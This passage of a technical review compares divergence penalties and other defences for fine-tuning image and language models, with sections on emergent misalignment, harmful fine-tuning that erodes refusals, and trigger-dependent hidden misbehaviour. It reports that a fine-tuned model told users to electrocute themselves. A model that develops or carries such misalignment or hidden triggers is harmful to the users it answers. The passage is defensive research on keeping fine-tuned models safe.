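*Balancing Performance and Diversity in GRPO Autoregressive Text-to-Image Post-Training* (Chiang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compares three penalties on two models that generate images token by token, LlamaGen and Janus-7B, varying only the divergence used to penalise distance from the reference model. Jensen–Shannon had the best or joint-best score in 16 of 24 comparisons with forward and reverse KL, but most differences were small. On one benchmark, Janus-7B's score on the reward used in training was 0.2834 with Jensen–Shannon, 0.2828 with reverse KL and 0.2827 with forward KL. Measures of diversity didn't consistently favour any of the three.

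Chiang and colleagues credit Jensen–Shannon's lead partly to the fact that its f′ is zero at u = 1, whereas f′ is 1 for reverse KL and −1 for forward KL. But adding a constant to f′ leaves the expected gradient unchanged, as Go and colleagues point out when they subtract a constant to reduce noise. The different values at u = 1 can therefore matter only through the noise they add.

Most image generators are diffusion models, which remove noise from an image step by step, or flow models, which follow a learned path from noise to an image. Calculating the exact probability of an image takes a lot of compute with either kind of model, so their versions of DPO compare prediction errors instead. The distance used in training therefore only approximates the one in the derivation.

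Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue for KL(policy‖target) in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*. Their method, DMPO, shares its name with an unrelated language-model method in the section on KL direction. The table compares their method with DPO on one set of prompts, using ImageReward, a model that predicts human preferences between images.

| Base model | Before training | DPO version | DMPO |
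|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | −0.15 | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.98 | 1.22 | 1.25 |

DMPO's lead over DPO shrinks as the base model improves. The theory would predict this if stronger networks come closer to representing the target, but the training settings also differed. On the oldest model, plain supervised fine-tuning scored 0.50, so much of DMPO's advantage there comes from a weak DPO baseline.

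*FlowCPO* (Han, Liao and colleagues, 2026) argues for the opposite direction, KL(target‖policy), in flow models. Its method trains one branch of the model on preferred images and a mirrored branch on rejected ones, and needs no new samples during training. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with training images from the model itself, FlowCPO scored 0.84 on GenEval, which tests whether an image contains the requested objects, and 0.87 on text rendering. FlowDPO, the flow version of DPO, scored 0.81 and 0.74. With training images from other models, FlowCPO still led on GenEval, but fine-tuning on only the preferred images beat it on several other measures.

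How a method uses the rejected images seems to matter at least as much as the direction of the KL. Fine-tuning on only the preferred images also minimises KL(target‖policy), but in the first setting it scored 0.74 and 0.70, below FlowDPO on both tests, so the direction can't be the whole explanation. In a separate test on GenEval, adding the mirrored branch raised the best score from 0.75 to 0.84, while pushing the model directly away from rejected images raised it only to 0.77.

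The two papers also label DPO differently. *FlowCPO* classifies FlowDPO as implicit reverse KL, whereas Li, Xu and colleagues classify the diffusion version as forward KL. Reverse KL fits the penalty DPO starts from, while forward KL fits the way its loss approaches the target. Neither paper tests its method against the other's, so they don't show which direction is better for images.

### What the measurements say about safety

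None of these experiments puts a limit on harmful responses and then varies the distance. Anthropic's dataset includes comparisons about harmlessness, but Wang and colleagues report a single accuracy for the whole dataset, and the f-PO experiments use only the helpfulness part.

Go and colleagues ran the experiment closest to those in earlier sections, with a limit on an average like the ones that define the safe sets there. A classifier rated GPT-2's text about Muslims as less respectful than its text about Christians, with an average score 0.68 times as high. The target was the policy nearest to GPT-2 in reverse KL that would make the average scores equal. Although this target was well defined, training raised the ratio to only 0.80 on average across the four fitting losses, which closed a little over a third of the gap. Total variation did worst because its gradient was very noisy for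 a model that started close to the target.

A falling **win rate** is a useful warning of over-optimisation, as in the summarisation experiment, but it doesn't measure harm, since a judge may prefer a fluent but dangerous answer. **Diversity** can help or hurt safety, because a model that keeps its refusals may also keep its rare harmful answers.

**Calibration** describes how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Wang and colleagues prove that fine-tuning can raise the expected calibration error by at most 2√(2·KL). That error never exceeds 1, so the bound is uninformative once the KL reaches 0.125. In their experiments, calibration worsened during training, and a larger β slowed the decline. They measured the model's confidence when choosing between two responses. This may be useful to someone who uses the model as a judge, but it doesn't measure how often the model gives a harmful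 answer.

To find out which distance is safer, a developer could train models on pairs in which the rejected response is harmful, tuning β for each distance until the models give harmful answers equally often. The models could still differ in how helpful they are and in how much probability they move to responses absent from the data. The chi-squared mixture should move little probability to such responses, but the summarisation experiment didn't test this.

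## Keeping a language model safe while it learns a new task

Companies that offer fine-tuning usually start from a model that already refuses dangerous requests. A customer then trains it on new examples, which can remove the refusals even if every example is harmless. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca, an ordinary collection of instructions and answers. The model failed to refuse 3% of harmful requests before this training and 87% afterwards.

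The reference model here is the safe model, so keeping the trained model near it should preserve safety. A developer can measure the distance between the two models in their outputs, internal activations or weights.

### Outputs, activations and weights

Supervised fine-tuning minimises a task loss, the average negative log-probability of the example responses. An **output penalty** adds the KL from the reference model, whose weights are θ₀:

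$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{x\sim D}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot|x))\big].$$

Here x is a prompt plus any part of the response already written, and the forward KL compares the two models' probabilities for the next token. D is the collection of texts on which the developer measures the distance, whether the customer's training data or something else.

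An **activation penalty** compares the vectors of numbers that pass between a network's layers. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, introduced one for image models under the name LDIFS:

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|\Phi_\theta(x_i)-\Phi_{\theta_0}(x_i)\|_2^2,$$

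where Φ joins the activations from several layers into one long vector.

A **weight penalty**, or anchor, uses the parameters themselves. The Euclidean and Fisher-weighted versions add, respectively,

$$\lambda\|\theta-\theta_0\|_2^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_{ii}\,(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})^2.$$

The Fisher-weighted version, known as elastic weight consolidation, keeps only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix. For small weight changes, it roughly approximates the KL divergence on the prompts the developer used to compute that matrix. The Euclidean anchor is the only one of these penalties that needs no prompts, but it depends on how the model is parameterized and ignores how each weight affects the model's output.

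Activation distance doesn't measure behaviour directly either. A network could rotate the activations in one layer and undo the rotation in the next without changing its outputs. And if one direction among thousands controls whether the model refuses, a change along it adds little to the total distance.

Mukhoti and colleagues compared activation and Euclidean weight penalties. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model that links images to text, on one recognition task and then tested it on others. Each cell gives accuracy on the new task, followed by the average percentage-point change in accuracy on the other tasks.

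| New task | No penalty | Euclidean on weights | Euclidean on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 97.5 / −8.7 | 96.5 / −2.1 | 97.0 / −0.3 |
| Satellite images | 98.9 / −3.8 | 98.2 / −0.9 | 98.2 / +1.3 |
| Traffic signs | 98.5 / −0.9 | 95.0 / +1.2 | 97.8 / +1.3 |

Both penalties reduced forgetting, and the activation penalty usually did so with less loss of performance on the new task. Models trained with it ended up further from the original in weights than those trained with the weight penalty, but closer in activations. These experiments measured recognition rather than safety, but they show that an activation penalty can work if it is strong enough.

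### A narrow lesson that spreads

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples can make a model misbehave on unrelated prompts, an effect called emergent misalignment. In the original case, GPT-4o, fine-tuned on insecure code, told users to electrocute themselves. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines emergent misalignment as an increase in misaligned behaviour outside the training domain that doesn't come from a loss of capability.

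In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) compared ways for a fine-tuning provider to prevent emergent misalignment. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about law, medicine, security or code, then asked it eight general questions in three formats each. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers. In the table, "Broad" is the share of these answers that were coherent but misaligned, and "In-domain" is the same share for held-out questions from the training domain.

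| Defence | Legal: broad | Legal: in-domain | Medical: broad | Medical: in-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 22.7% | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| KL on the training data | 2.2% | 8.7% | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| Activation distance | 26.8% | 22.0% | 20.2% | 51.3% |
| Selected safety data | 0.8% | 21.7% | 1.5% | 52.4% |

Kaczér and colleagues count a high in-domain figure as a success because it means the model still learned what was in the customer's data. By that standard KL did only moderately well, while activation distance prevented nothing.

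The best defence overall added 5% more examples of good answers to harmless prompts. The researchers deliberately misaligned several models, then chose answers to which those models gave much lower probability than the aligned model did. They left out refusals, which had made the trained model less coherent. The advantage was less clear on the larger Qwen2.5-32B. With medical data, broad misalignment was 7.9% after adding 5% selected examples, compared with 2.5% for KL. Adding 50% reduced it to 0.4%.

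Each score comes from a single training run. The same KL setting on legal data appears twice in the paper, with broad misalignment of 2.2% and 3.0%. Noise of that size can't explain a fall from 25%, but it could easily reverse the order of two good defences. The small set of questions is another weakness. Domingues and colleagues tested eight kinds of misbehaviour on about 3,200 prompts and found that models with nearly the same rate on the usual eight questions could misbehave in very different ways.

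### Was the activation penalty strong enough?

Kaczér and colleagues tried the activation penalty at five strengths from 0.01 to 1.0. Broad misalignment stayed between 25.3% and 26.9% on legal data and between 20.2% and 21.7% on medical data, and in-domain misalignment hardly changed either. If the penalty had been keeping the model near the reference, raising its strength a hundredfold should have slowed learning somewhere. The flat results suggest that the penalty never affected training much, so they don't show that activation distance fails as a defence.

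Mukhoti and colleagues tried values of λ up to 100 and chose 10, ten times the highest value in the language-model experiment. These values aren't directly comparable, because Mukhoti and colleagues scaled each layer's activations to length 1 before comparing them, and the formula in Kaczér and colleagues' paper doesn't include this step. Raw activations are usually much longer than 1, so the same λ should give a stronger penalty without the scaling, which makes the flat results harder to explain. Reporting the activation distance at the end of each run would show whether the penalty reduced it.

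### What the KL penalty cost in learning

Kaczér and colleagues tested whether the defences block harmless learning by building arithmetic tasks in which the operators change meaning. In one tier, plus and times swap roles. The model scored 30% on this tier after ordinary fine-tuning. With the KL penalty, it scored 0%, the same as before training, and it also failed to learn the other two tiers with changed operators.

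The KL penalty didn't interfere with learning to answer questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The score rose from 0% to 44.6% with the penalty and to 41.6% without it. Kaczér and colleagues chose this task because it should require new knowledge, but the answers are copied from a text in the prompt. The reference model may therefore already have given the right words a fair probability, and mostly needed to learn the expected format. Redefined arithmetic, in contrast, requires tokens to which the reference model gives a low probability.

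Even so, a KL penalty of this strength shouldn't block the arithmetic completely. Suppose the training data always give one particular next token. If the task loss and a forward KL are averages over the same positions, the best policy is a weighted average of the data and the reference model:

$$\pi(a)=\frac{\text{data}(a)+\lambda\,\pi_{\theta_0}(a)}{1+\lambda}.$$

At λ = 0.1, the strength used in the experiment, the new token gets a probability of at least 91%, however unlikely it was before. With reverse KL, a token that started at one in a million still gets just under 70%. An answer with several such tokens would often but not always go wrong.

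The failure therefore probably comes from the implementation or the short training run. For example, if the code summed the KL over the tokens of a response but averaged the task loss, the penalty would be many times stronger than intended. The result covers only one setting, so a developer who sees the same failure should try a smaller λ before giving up on KL.

The strength ablation on harmful data shows how much depends on that choice.

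| KL strength | Medical: broad | Medical: in-domain | Code: broad | Code: in-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 51.7% | 4.0% | 51.6% |
| 0.01 | 15.4% | 53.4% | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 0.03 | 10.3% | 52.5% | 0.5% | 50.2% |
| 0.1 | 1.6% | 35.8% | 0.4% | 25.7% |
| 0.3 | 0.0% | 6.6% | 0.0% | 7.5% |

On code, a strength of 0.03 removed most of the broad misalignment and almost none of the in-domain learning. On medical data, the same strength removed only half of the broad misalignment, and the next higher strength also reduced in-domain learning.

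A KL penalty may work partly by slowing training. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, followed models through fine-tuning and found that broad misalignment appears late, after the model has nearly learned the narrow task. In their medical experiments, stopping early avoided broader untruthfulness in 67% of cases. A fair test of any distance penalty would therefore include a run without the penalty, stopped when it reaches the same in-domain score as the penalized run.

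### Why a small change in weights can be the unsafe one

In *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues argue that keeping a model's weights close to their starting values may favour general misalignment over misalignment only in the training domain. As Kaczér and colleagues summarise it, the general solution takes a smaller change in weights and is also more stable. A KL penalty can steer training towards the narrow solution, but general misalignment returns after a little further training without the penalty.

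A model with two weights shows how this could happen. Let x be the change in a weight that affects all prompts and y the change in a weight that affects only the training domain. The model's behaviour changes by 2x + y on training prompts and by 2x on other prompts. Learning the task requires 2x + y = 1. For small changes, the KL is proportional to the squared change in behaviour. The table gives the nearest solution under each distance.

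| Distance from the reference | x | y | Change on other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean on weights | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Diagonal Fisher, computed on training prompts | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| KL on training prompts | any value | 1 − 2x | not determined |
| KL on other prompts | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Euclidean distance favours the shared weight because changing it by a given amount has a larger effect. A stronger anchor doesn't help, because it shrinks both weights, x and y, in the same proportion. The model then learns less of the task, while other prompts still change 80% as much as training prompts. KL on the training prompts is the same for every solution that learns the task. Minimising KL on other prompts gives the narrow solution, even though its squared length in weights is five times that of the Euclidean solution.

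The example also shows why the misalignment could return once the KL is removed. At the narrow solution (0, 1), the gradient of the task behaviour is still (2, 1). If training keeps strengthening that behaviour, as it usually does with a cross-entropy loss, 80% of each further gain comes through the shared weight and spreads to other prompts. A customer who receives the weights could therefore bring back the misalignment by training them for a few more steps.

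Two weights can't represent everything a language model does, and which solution is smaller depends on the parametrisation. Kaczér and colleagues also didn't test weight anchoring, so the argument still needs a direct experiment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports a related result that points the same way. It varied the learning schedule to look for other solutions to a narrow task, and found no strong runs that stayed better aligned in general while fitting the training data equally well.

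### Projecting onto a safety subspace

*Safe LoRA* also works with weights, but it tries to find the directions that matter for safety. LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves each original weight matrix W alone and learns an update ΔW, the product of two thin matrices. For each layer, Hsu, Lin and colleagues subtract the weights of a model without safety training from those of a model with it:

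$$V=W_{\text{aligned}}-W_{\text{unaligned}}.$$

In practice these are the published chat and base versions of the same model. The method treats the directions spanned by V as a safety subspace and projects the update onto it, with either an exact or a faster approximate matrix:

$$\hat C=V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top,\qquad C=\frac{VV^\top}{\|V\|_F},$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. It replaces ΔW by CΔW only in layers where the cosine similarity between the two is below a threshold.

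The exact version gives the nearest update in Euclidean distance within the subspace. Unlike the safe sets in earlier sections, that subspace doesn't limit harmful behaviour. It contains −V as well as V, and an update of −V would remove the safety training completely. The exact projection leaves that update unchanged, so its similarity is 1. The similarity is never negative, because the inner product of ΔW and VVᵀΔW is the squared norm of VᵀΔW. The test can therefore detect updates that are unrelated to V but not updates that oppose it.

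If V is square and invertible, Ĉ is the identity matrix and the projection does nothing. Yet the projection lowered the harmfulness score of a model trained on purely harmful data from 4.66 to 1.18 on a scale from 1 to 5. Either V was far from invertible in the projected layers or the computed inverse was inaccurate.

C's effect depends on the size of V, so C isn't a true projection. If V has a norm of 2, spread evenly over 4,096 directions, C shrinks every update about 2,000-fold, which nearly eliminates the update.

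When the training data is purely harmful, applying C looks much like deleting the fine-tuning. Hsu, Lin and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and then applied C in every layer. The resulting model had a harmfulness score of 1.055, compared with 1.058 before any fine-tuning, and it failed to refuse 3.03% of harmful requests both times.

A mixed dataset is a better test because it also teaches the model a useful skill. The researchers trained the model on 1,000 dialogue summaries and the same 100 harmful examples, then applied C in only seven layers. Harmfulness fell from 2.63 to 1.30, while the summarisation score fell only from 50.7% to 49.8%, still well above the 34% it had before fine-tuning. Much of the damage to safety therefore seems to depend on a few layers. Deleting the updates in those seven layers, instead of applying C, would show whether the subspace adds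 anything.

*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) offers some support for the idea that safety has its own directions. In its experiments, using LoRA to train a model to refuse changed the weights in a few directions largely orthogonal to the original model's transformations. But a customer's later update may still change the weights along those directions.

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, use the same similarity test but blend each layer the test flags with the matching layer of a model trained on safe answers to harmful prompts. After fine-tuning on mathematics, 28.3% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to a set of harmful requests were unsafe. Safe LoRA reduced this to 15.1% and SafeMERGE to 8.8%, with similar accuracy in mathematics. SafeMERGE had the advantage of extra safety data.

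Choosing the layers by Euclidean distance instead of cosine similarity left 17.4% of responses unsafe and lowered mathematics accuracy to 42.1%. The model had scored 73.8% before learning the task, so the blending must have damaged the model as well as undone its fine-tuning. This result is only weak evidence about how a Euclidean penalty would work during training.

### The prompts on which to measure

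A model can have a KL of zero on one set of prompts and still behave in any way on prompts it can distinguish from them. Another drawback of measuring KL on the customer's training data is that the model must change its behaviour there to learn the task.

Kaczér and colleagues tested another method, in which they mixed the original model's answers to general, harmless prompts into the training data. Learning from these answers minimises forward KL on those prompts, as with the stored answers in the section on KL direction, so the method in effect moves the distance measurement to those prompts.

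| Where training compares the model with the reference | Legal: broad | Legal: in-domain | Medical: broad | Medical: in-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful training data, λ = 0.1 | 2.2% | 8.7% | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| General prompts, 5% extra data | 2.5% | 23.4% | 4.5% | 54.0% |
| General prompts, 50% extra data | 0.5% | 23.8% | 0.6% | 53.3% |

With enough general prompts, the model learned everything in its training data and showed less broad misalignment than with KL on that data. This fits the two-weight example. (The paper's main results for this method match its runs with 20% extra data, although the text gives 5%. The figures here come from the ablation.)

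The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because KL compares all next-token probabilities while the other method learns from sampled text, and the extra data also mean more training. KL on the harmful data had one clear advantage on legal data, where it left only 2% of general answers incoherent, compared with about 14% for either amount of general data.

Mixed-in data can also affect a model through superficial features. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples initially seemed to reverse emergent misalignment almost immediately, but much of that effect disappeared once the researchers matched the lengths of the responses. Anyone comparing sets of safety data should also control for response length.

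*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures the KL on harmful requests instead. It defends against a customer who hides harmful examples in an otherwise ordinary dataset. The provider keeps a small set of harmful prompts and uses the forward KL on them as an alignment loss.

Let g be the gradient of the customer's task loss and h the gradient of this alignment loss. If their inner product is negative, a step that lowers the task loss raises the alignment loss. The method then removes the conflicting part of g and adds h with a weight ρ:

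$$g'=g-\frac{g^\top h}{\|h\|^2}\,h,\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,(g'+\rho h).$$

The first formula is a Euclidean projection of the gradient. Yi and colleagues train with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each coordinate after the projection, so the actual step may still conflict with h. The same kind of mismatch moved PCPO's stopping point in the section on constrained reinforcement learning.

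The KL also changes what counts as a conflict. The KL and its gradient are both zero at the reference model. After one ordinary step of −ηg, the KL's gradient is about −ηFg, where F is the Fisher matrix on the harmful prompts. Its inner product with g is −ηgᵀFg, which is negative whenever the step changed the answers to those prompts. The method therefore resists all drift on these prompts, including harmless changes of wording.

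Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on a sentiment task, with harmful examples making up between 5% and 25% of the data. Without a defence, an average of 49.4% of the model's responses to harmful requests were unsafe. SafeGrad reduced this to 4.0%, and accuracy on the task fell only from 94.3% to 93.7%.

Results with 20% harmful data roughly separate the effect of the projection from that of the KL. When 100 safe answers were simply mixed into the training data, 32.7% of responses were unsafe. SafeGrad reduced this to 11.7% with an ordinary supervised loss on safe answers, and to 4.4% with the KL. The KL mattered more when safety data were scarce. With only ten safety examples, 4.6% of responses were unsafe with the KL, compared with 31.5% with the supervised loss. The KL uses the reference model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each token, so each example provides more information.

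However, the test prompts came from the same collection as the safety prompts and the harmful training examples. The results therefore show that the model kept refusing the kind of request the provider used to measure the distance, but not how it would answer the ordinary questions that reveal emergent misalignment.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to choose prompts before training begins. The researchers took 822 real chat prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. For each prompt, they measured how far the model's activations before fine-tuning were from its average activations on the harmful training data. The closer the prompt, the more harmful the answer tended to be after fine-tuning. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07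 before fine-tuning.

That figure probably overstates how well the method predicts the answer to a single prompt, because the researchers averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the best layer for each model. For three of the four training datasets, open-ended prompts tended to be closer, which could explain part of the pattern. Changing only the format of the training examples, such as turning medical advice into code, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

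A provider could use this to measure KL mainly on prompts that resemble the customer's data in format and subject but fall outside the task, where the damage is likely to be greatest. The provider should also include harmful requests, since ordinary fine-tuning erodes refusals, and a sample of unrelated prompts, since distance predicts only imperfectly how the damage spreads. It should leave out prompts on which the customer wants different behaviour, or the penalty will hinder the model from learning the task.

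Some of these prompts should also include contexts that resemble the training data, such as a system message about code. Domingues and colleagues cite earlier work where some defences only hid emergent misalignment: the models passed the standard questions but misbehaved when the context contained a trigger. A KL penalty applied only to plain questions could fail in the same way.

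## Which policy results when no distance is written down

Training ends at one policy even when the developer leaves out every penalty, projection and trust region. Many policies may earn the highest reward, and which one training reaches depends on where it starts and how the optimiser turns gradients into steps. In some simple cases, the result is provably the solution nearest the start, measured by a distance that nobody chose explicitly.

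### One equation with two unknowns

*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) studies linear models with more parameters than data points, so infinitely many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly. In one of its examples, the weights only have to satisfy w₁ + 2w₂ = 1. Suppose training starts at (1, 1) and minimises the squared error (w₁ + 2w₂ − 1)².

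Every gradient of this error is a multiple of (1, 2), so gradient descent starting from (1, 1) can only move along the line (1, 1) + a(1, 2). The only solution on that line is (0.6, 0.2). Because the line meets the set of solutions at a right angle, this is the solution nearest to the starting point in Euclidean distance.

**Mirror descent** applies the gradient to a transformed version of the weights. The developer picks a convex function ψ, and each update is

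$$\nabla\psi(w_{t+1})=\nabla\psi(w_t)-\eta\,\nabla L(w_t),$$

where L is the loss and η the step size. With ψ(w) = Σ(wᵢ log wᵢ − wᵢ), the transformed weights are log w. They start at (0, 0) and move along (1, 2), so the weights have the form (eᵃ, e²ᵃ). The only solution of that form is (0.5, 0.25). It minimises the divergence that belongs to ψ,

$$D_\psi(w,w_0)=\psi(w)-\psi(w_0)-\nabla\psi(w_0)^\top(w-w_0),$$

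which for this ψ is reverse KL extended to weights that needn't add up to 1.

| Method | Solution | Euclidean distance from start | D from start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.894 | 0.572 |
| Mirror descent | (0.5, 0.25) | 0.901 | 0.557 |

Gunasekar and colleagues prove that mirror descent reaches the solution with the smallest D_ψ from the starting point, provided the loss is lowest at one finite prediction and training brings it to zero. The solution doesn't depend on the step sizes or on whether training uses random subsets of the data.

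If the natural gradient's metric is the second derivative of ψ, it follows the same path as mirror descent only when the steps are infinitely small. For example, this metric is the identity matrix at (1, 1), so one step from there with η = 0.1 lands exactly on (0.6, 0.2), the gradient-descent solution, and stops there.

The result also fails for some common losses and optimisers. On separable data, no finite weights minimise the logistic loss, so the weights grow forever and there is no nearest solution. Gunasekar and colleagues show that the outcome of AdaGrad, an optimiser that rescales each coordinate, depends on the step size and starting conditions. None of these theorems covers AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models.

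### The optimum that natural-gradient flow selects

Müller and colleagues prove a similar result for policies. Expected reward is a weighted sum over the occupancy measure, and several occupancy measures may give the same highest value. Müller and colleagues use the Fisher matrix of the occupancy measure in their natural gradient, whereas Kakade's more common version averages the Fisher matrices of the action probabilities at each state.

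Let μ_t be the occupancy measure at training time t, and let D* be the set of occupancy measures with the highest reward. Then

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mu_t=\arg\min_{\mu\in D^*}\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\mu_0).$$

The theorem has four assumptions:

- The task has finitely many states and actions, and the discount factor is below 1.
- Every policy visits every state with positive discounted probability.
- The parameters can represent every policy that gives all actions positive probability, and small parameter changes can produce every small change in such a policy.
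- Training follows the exact natural gradient in infinitely small steps.

Convergence is exponentially fast. Call the limit μ*. There is a constant Δ > 0 such that, for any κ below Δ and all times t after some t_κ,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu^*\|\mu_t)\le \mathrm{KL}(\mu^*\|\mu_0)\,e^{-\kappa(t-t_\kappa)}.$$

Δ is small when some policy loses little reward by leaving the optimal set, relative to how much its occupancy measure changes.

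The proof uses the fact, from the section on nearest safe policies, that the flow at time t is at the μ_t that maximises reward minus 1/t times the reverse KL from the start. Any optimal μ′ has at least as high a reward as μ_t, but μ_t has at least as high a penalised objective, so the KL of μ_t is no larger than that of μ′. The flow is therefore never further from its start than the nearest optimal policy is, and any limit it reaches in D* must be that policy.

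If the starting occupancy measure has the highest entropy the task allows, the KL penalty acts as an entropy bonus. The flow then passes through the solutions of the entropy-regularised problem and ends at the optimal policy with the most varied states and actions.

Training longer is thus like weakening the penalty. Stopping at t = 10 gives the same policy as a penalty with β = 0.1. In the limit of long training, the starting policy only breaks ties between policies with equal reward.

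An explicit penalty removes this dependence on the starting policy. *A Fisher-Rao Gradient Flow for Entropy-Regularised Markov Decision Processes in Polish Spaces* (Kerimkulov, Leahy and colleagues, 2023) analyses a problem with a fixed KL penalty for moving away from a reference distribution over actions. The problem has exactly one optimal policy, determined by the reward and the reference, and the paper's gradient flow converges to it from any suitable starting policy.

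When the network can't represent every policy, Müller and colleagues guarantee only that the reward approaches its maximum to within an error that grows with the chi-squared divergence between the optimal and current occupancy measures. They no longer show which optimum training reaches.

### Ordinary policy gradients need not behave this way

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that on-policy reinforcement learning, in which a language model learns from its own current responses, has the same tendency. Of the policies that solve a new task, they expect training to reach one close in KL to the starting model, even without a KL penalty.

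Their theorem concerns an idealised procedure with rewards of 0 and 1. Each round discards the policy's wrong responses, then fits the model to the filtered distribution. The discarding step is the same reverse-KL projection as for a cost limit of zero. If every fit is exact and the model's policies form an exponential family, the procedure converges to the always-correct policy with the smallest reverse KL from the starting policy. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that a neural network's policies generally don't form an exponential family.

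Exact fitting is also a strong assumption, because a policy-gradient update takes only a small step towards the filtered distribution. The paper's extension of the theorem to inexact fits with finite total error is wrong as stated. Suppose a model gives two correct answers in the ratio 3 to 1, an error in the first fit changes this to 4 to 1, and every later fit is exact. The total error is finite, but training ends at 4 to 1.

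Ordinary gradient ascent on the logits can end further from the starting model than natural-gradient flow does. In the earlier example, the model starts by giving two correct answers 15% and 5% of the time and is wrong otherwise. Natural-gradient flow ends at 75% and 25%, with a reverse KL of 1.61 from the start. Ordinary gradient ascent keeps e^(−z₁) − e^(−z₂) constant, where z₁ and z₂ are the logits of the correct answers. As z₁ grows without limit, z₂ levels off, so the second answer's probability goes to zero and the reverse KL ends at 1.90. The tendency that Shenfeld and colleagues describe therefore needs experimental support.

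### What the RL's Razor experiments measured

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. For each task, they compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the same prompts. The reinforcement learning used a reward of 1 for success and no KL penalty. They measured forgetting as the fall in performance on unrelated tasks, which were opening and closing drawers for the robot, and six benchmarks of common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction following and coding for the language model.

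Because learning more usually means forgetting more, the researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved. With reinforcement learning, scores on earlier tasks barely changed as the new skill improved. With supervised fine-tuning, those scores fell, most sharply in mathematics. Larger models, up to 14 billion parameters, showed the same trade-off under supervised fine-tuning.

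Who wrote the responses mattered more than whether training used wrong answers. On science questions, a model trained only on its own correct responses kept its old abilities about as well as one trained with GRPO. SimPO, which learns from correct and incorrect responses written by other models, behaved like supervised fine-tuning.

To find what predicts forgetting, researchers used a small image network that had learned to recognise both digits and clothing. They trained it to tell even digits from odd ones, accepting any digit of the right parity as a correct answer, and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing. They then fitted a quadratic curve to forgetting as a function of each distance. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting each curve explained.

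| Distance from the original network | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation on the new task | 0.80 |
| Euclidean distance between output probabilities on the new task | 0.56 |
| Fisher-weighted distance between weights | 0.58 |
| Euclidean distance between activations | 0.55 |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 0.34 |

Forward and reverse KL predicted forgetting almost equally well, and total variation came third. Euclidean distance between output probabilities did only about as well as the Fisher-weighted distance between weights, so comparing outputs isn't enough by itself to predict forgetting well. For the language models, forward KL had an R² of 0.71.

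In a further test, the researchers built labels for supervised fine-tuning that were always correct and otherwise as close as possible to the original network's predictions. A network trained on these labels forgot less than the one trained with reinforcement learning. The paper's formula for the labels minimises forward KL, which is infinite for any always-correct labelling, so the researchers presumably rescaled the original probabilities over the correct digits. A network trained on a reinforcement-learning run's outputs also matched that run's trade-off. Both results suggest that the final policy matters more than the algorithm that produced it.

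### Replications and objections

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found the same gap between the methods in Llama and Qwen models. They trained each model on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or arithmetic puzzles (Countdown), then tested it on the other two tasks, as well as on competition mathematics and two safety datasets. Gains and drops are in percentage points, and a negative drop is an improvement.

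| Model and new task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: drop elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

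These GRPO runs used a KL penalty with β = 0.05. Removing it left the trade-off about the same, except for Llama models trained on IFEval.

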